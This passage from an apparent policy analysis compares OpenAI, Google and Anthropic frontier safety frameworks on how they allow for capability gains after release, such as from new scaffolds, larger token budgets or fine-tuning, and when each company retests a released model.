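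AISI recommends reporting results as a curve across token budgets instead of a single score. For the hypothetical model, the curve would show a score of 20% at about 14 million tokens, and readers could apply their own assumptions about prices and attackers' budgets. It would also show whether the score was still rising when the test ended. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each evaluation by checking whether a model has stopped solving harder tasks as its budget grows.

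Testers who can't measure performance across a full range of budgets can at least disclose their limits on tokens, turns, time and cost. Otherwise, readers can't distinguish a weak model from one that ran out of budget. AISI reported in March 2026 that some organisations disclosed these limits but that the practice was inconsistent. Even a full curve of performance against budget can underestimate a model, because a new scaffold or fine-tuned copy could shift the whole curve upwards.

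### What makes a developer test again

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares policies from twelve companies and finds that seven address elicitation and nine address how often to test. Several of those policies have since changed. The current ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all allow for post-release gains to some extent, but none sets a numerical margin for them.

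| Document | Allowance for later gains | Main reasons to reassess a released model | Would a new scaffold or tool be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Treats one-time elicitation as a lower bound | New agents, major features, fine-tuning access, release of weights, unexpectedly strong updates | Possibly, if OpenAI deploys it and it matters enough |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | "Appropriate safety margins", with no size given | Further training, riskier integrations, serious incidents, six-month check | Possibly, if it materially increases risk |
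| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Alert thresholds and a safety buffer, with no general size given | New model versions with materially greater abilities | Not a named trigger |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | No stated margin | Risk Report every three to six months; extra analysis for more capable models | Not a named trigger |

OpenAI has the broadest list of triggers. Under its Preparedness Framework, it tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best scaffolds available at the time. If it plans to release the weights, it may also fine-tune the model, as it did with gpt-oss. If it later decides to offer fine-tuning or add a significant feature, the framework requires another assessment when the existing one no longer reasonably applies because of the change.

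These triggers mostly concern OpenAI's own deployments. For cases where an outsider publishes a much better scaffold for an existing model, OpenAI has committed to monitor advances in elicitation and reassess its evaluations "as needed", which allows for a retest but sets no deadline. A footnote also exempts most fine-tuned versions of models below the High threshold from additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in ability.

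OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal obligations, including those under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI commits to complete a new risk assessment and update its report on the model if it has reasonable grounds to think the case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Its examples include further training that materially changes the model's abilities, a serious incident, and new uses or integrations with OpenAI's systems that materially increase risk. A powerful new tool could count as such an integration. The examples don't include outside scaffolds, although the general wording could cover them.

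OpenAI also checks every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The first exception could hide a post-release gain if OpenAI considers only whether the weights have changed, because testing the same model with the latest scaffold might show a large increase in ability.

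Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies more on anticipating gains. Google sets alert thresholds to flag models that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It tries to test with the scaffolds and inference budgets that people are likely to use, and may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress makes its safety buffer inadequate. However, Google fully reassesses a model only when a new version has materially greater abilities. It checks for such changes when it finishes a round of post-training, so an outside scaffold would not trigger a full reassessment, though Google's monitoring after release might still detect the scaffold's effects.

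Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report covering all publicly deployed models at least every six months, so Anthropic has to reconsider older models regularly. Between reports, it publishes an additional analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The main text does not list a new scaffold or tool as a reason for such an analysis. A report can describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a gain that emerges just after that date might not be included in a public report for about seven months.

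None of the four documents sets different numerical margins for different domains, but the companies treat some domains differently. Google acknowledges that outsiders may put far more effort into elicitation than its own testers do, so its tests need to be conservative. It makes an exception for machine learning research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try significantly harder than it does. It may therefore use its own research progress as evidence in that domain. This is reasonable for a company that already uses its models heavily for that work, but Li and colleagues found that an outside scaffold could beat the developer's own.

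Google has also added a lower tier of thresholds for risks that may appear earlier. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, machine learning research, and misalignment, but not cyber operations or manipulation. Anthropic's table of capability thresholds has no entry specifically for cyber operations. These choices may reflect judgements about the severity of harm, but they don't follow the evidence on computing budgets, which would justify a particularly wide margin for cyber operations.

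OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. Its newer legal framework treats the related risk of harmful manipulation as exploratory, and OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring suits this domain because tests need thousands of people. But it can detect only manipulation that has already begun, so it gives little advance warning.

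A developer can also apply a margin without a number by treating a model that might have crossed the threshold as if it had. OpenAI did this with Astra before its release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that the company could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", its highest cyber threshold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold "with the right tools and access". Acting on the earlier doubt gave OpenAI 25 extra days. The same approach could work for a released model, but only if someone retests it.

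OpenAI's retesting rules may soon change. On August 18, OpenAI announced a revision of its Preparedness Framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but its September decision on Astra still used the existing thresholds.
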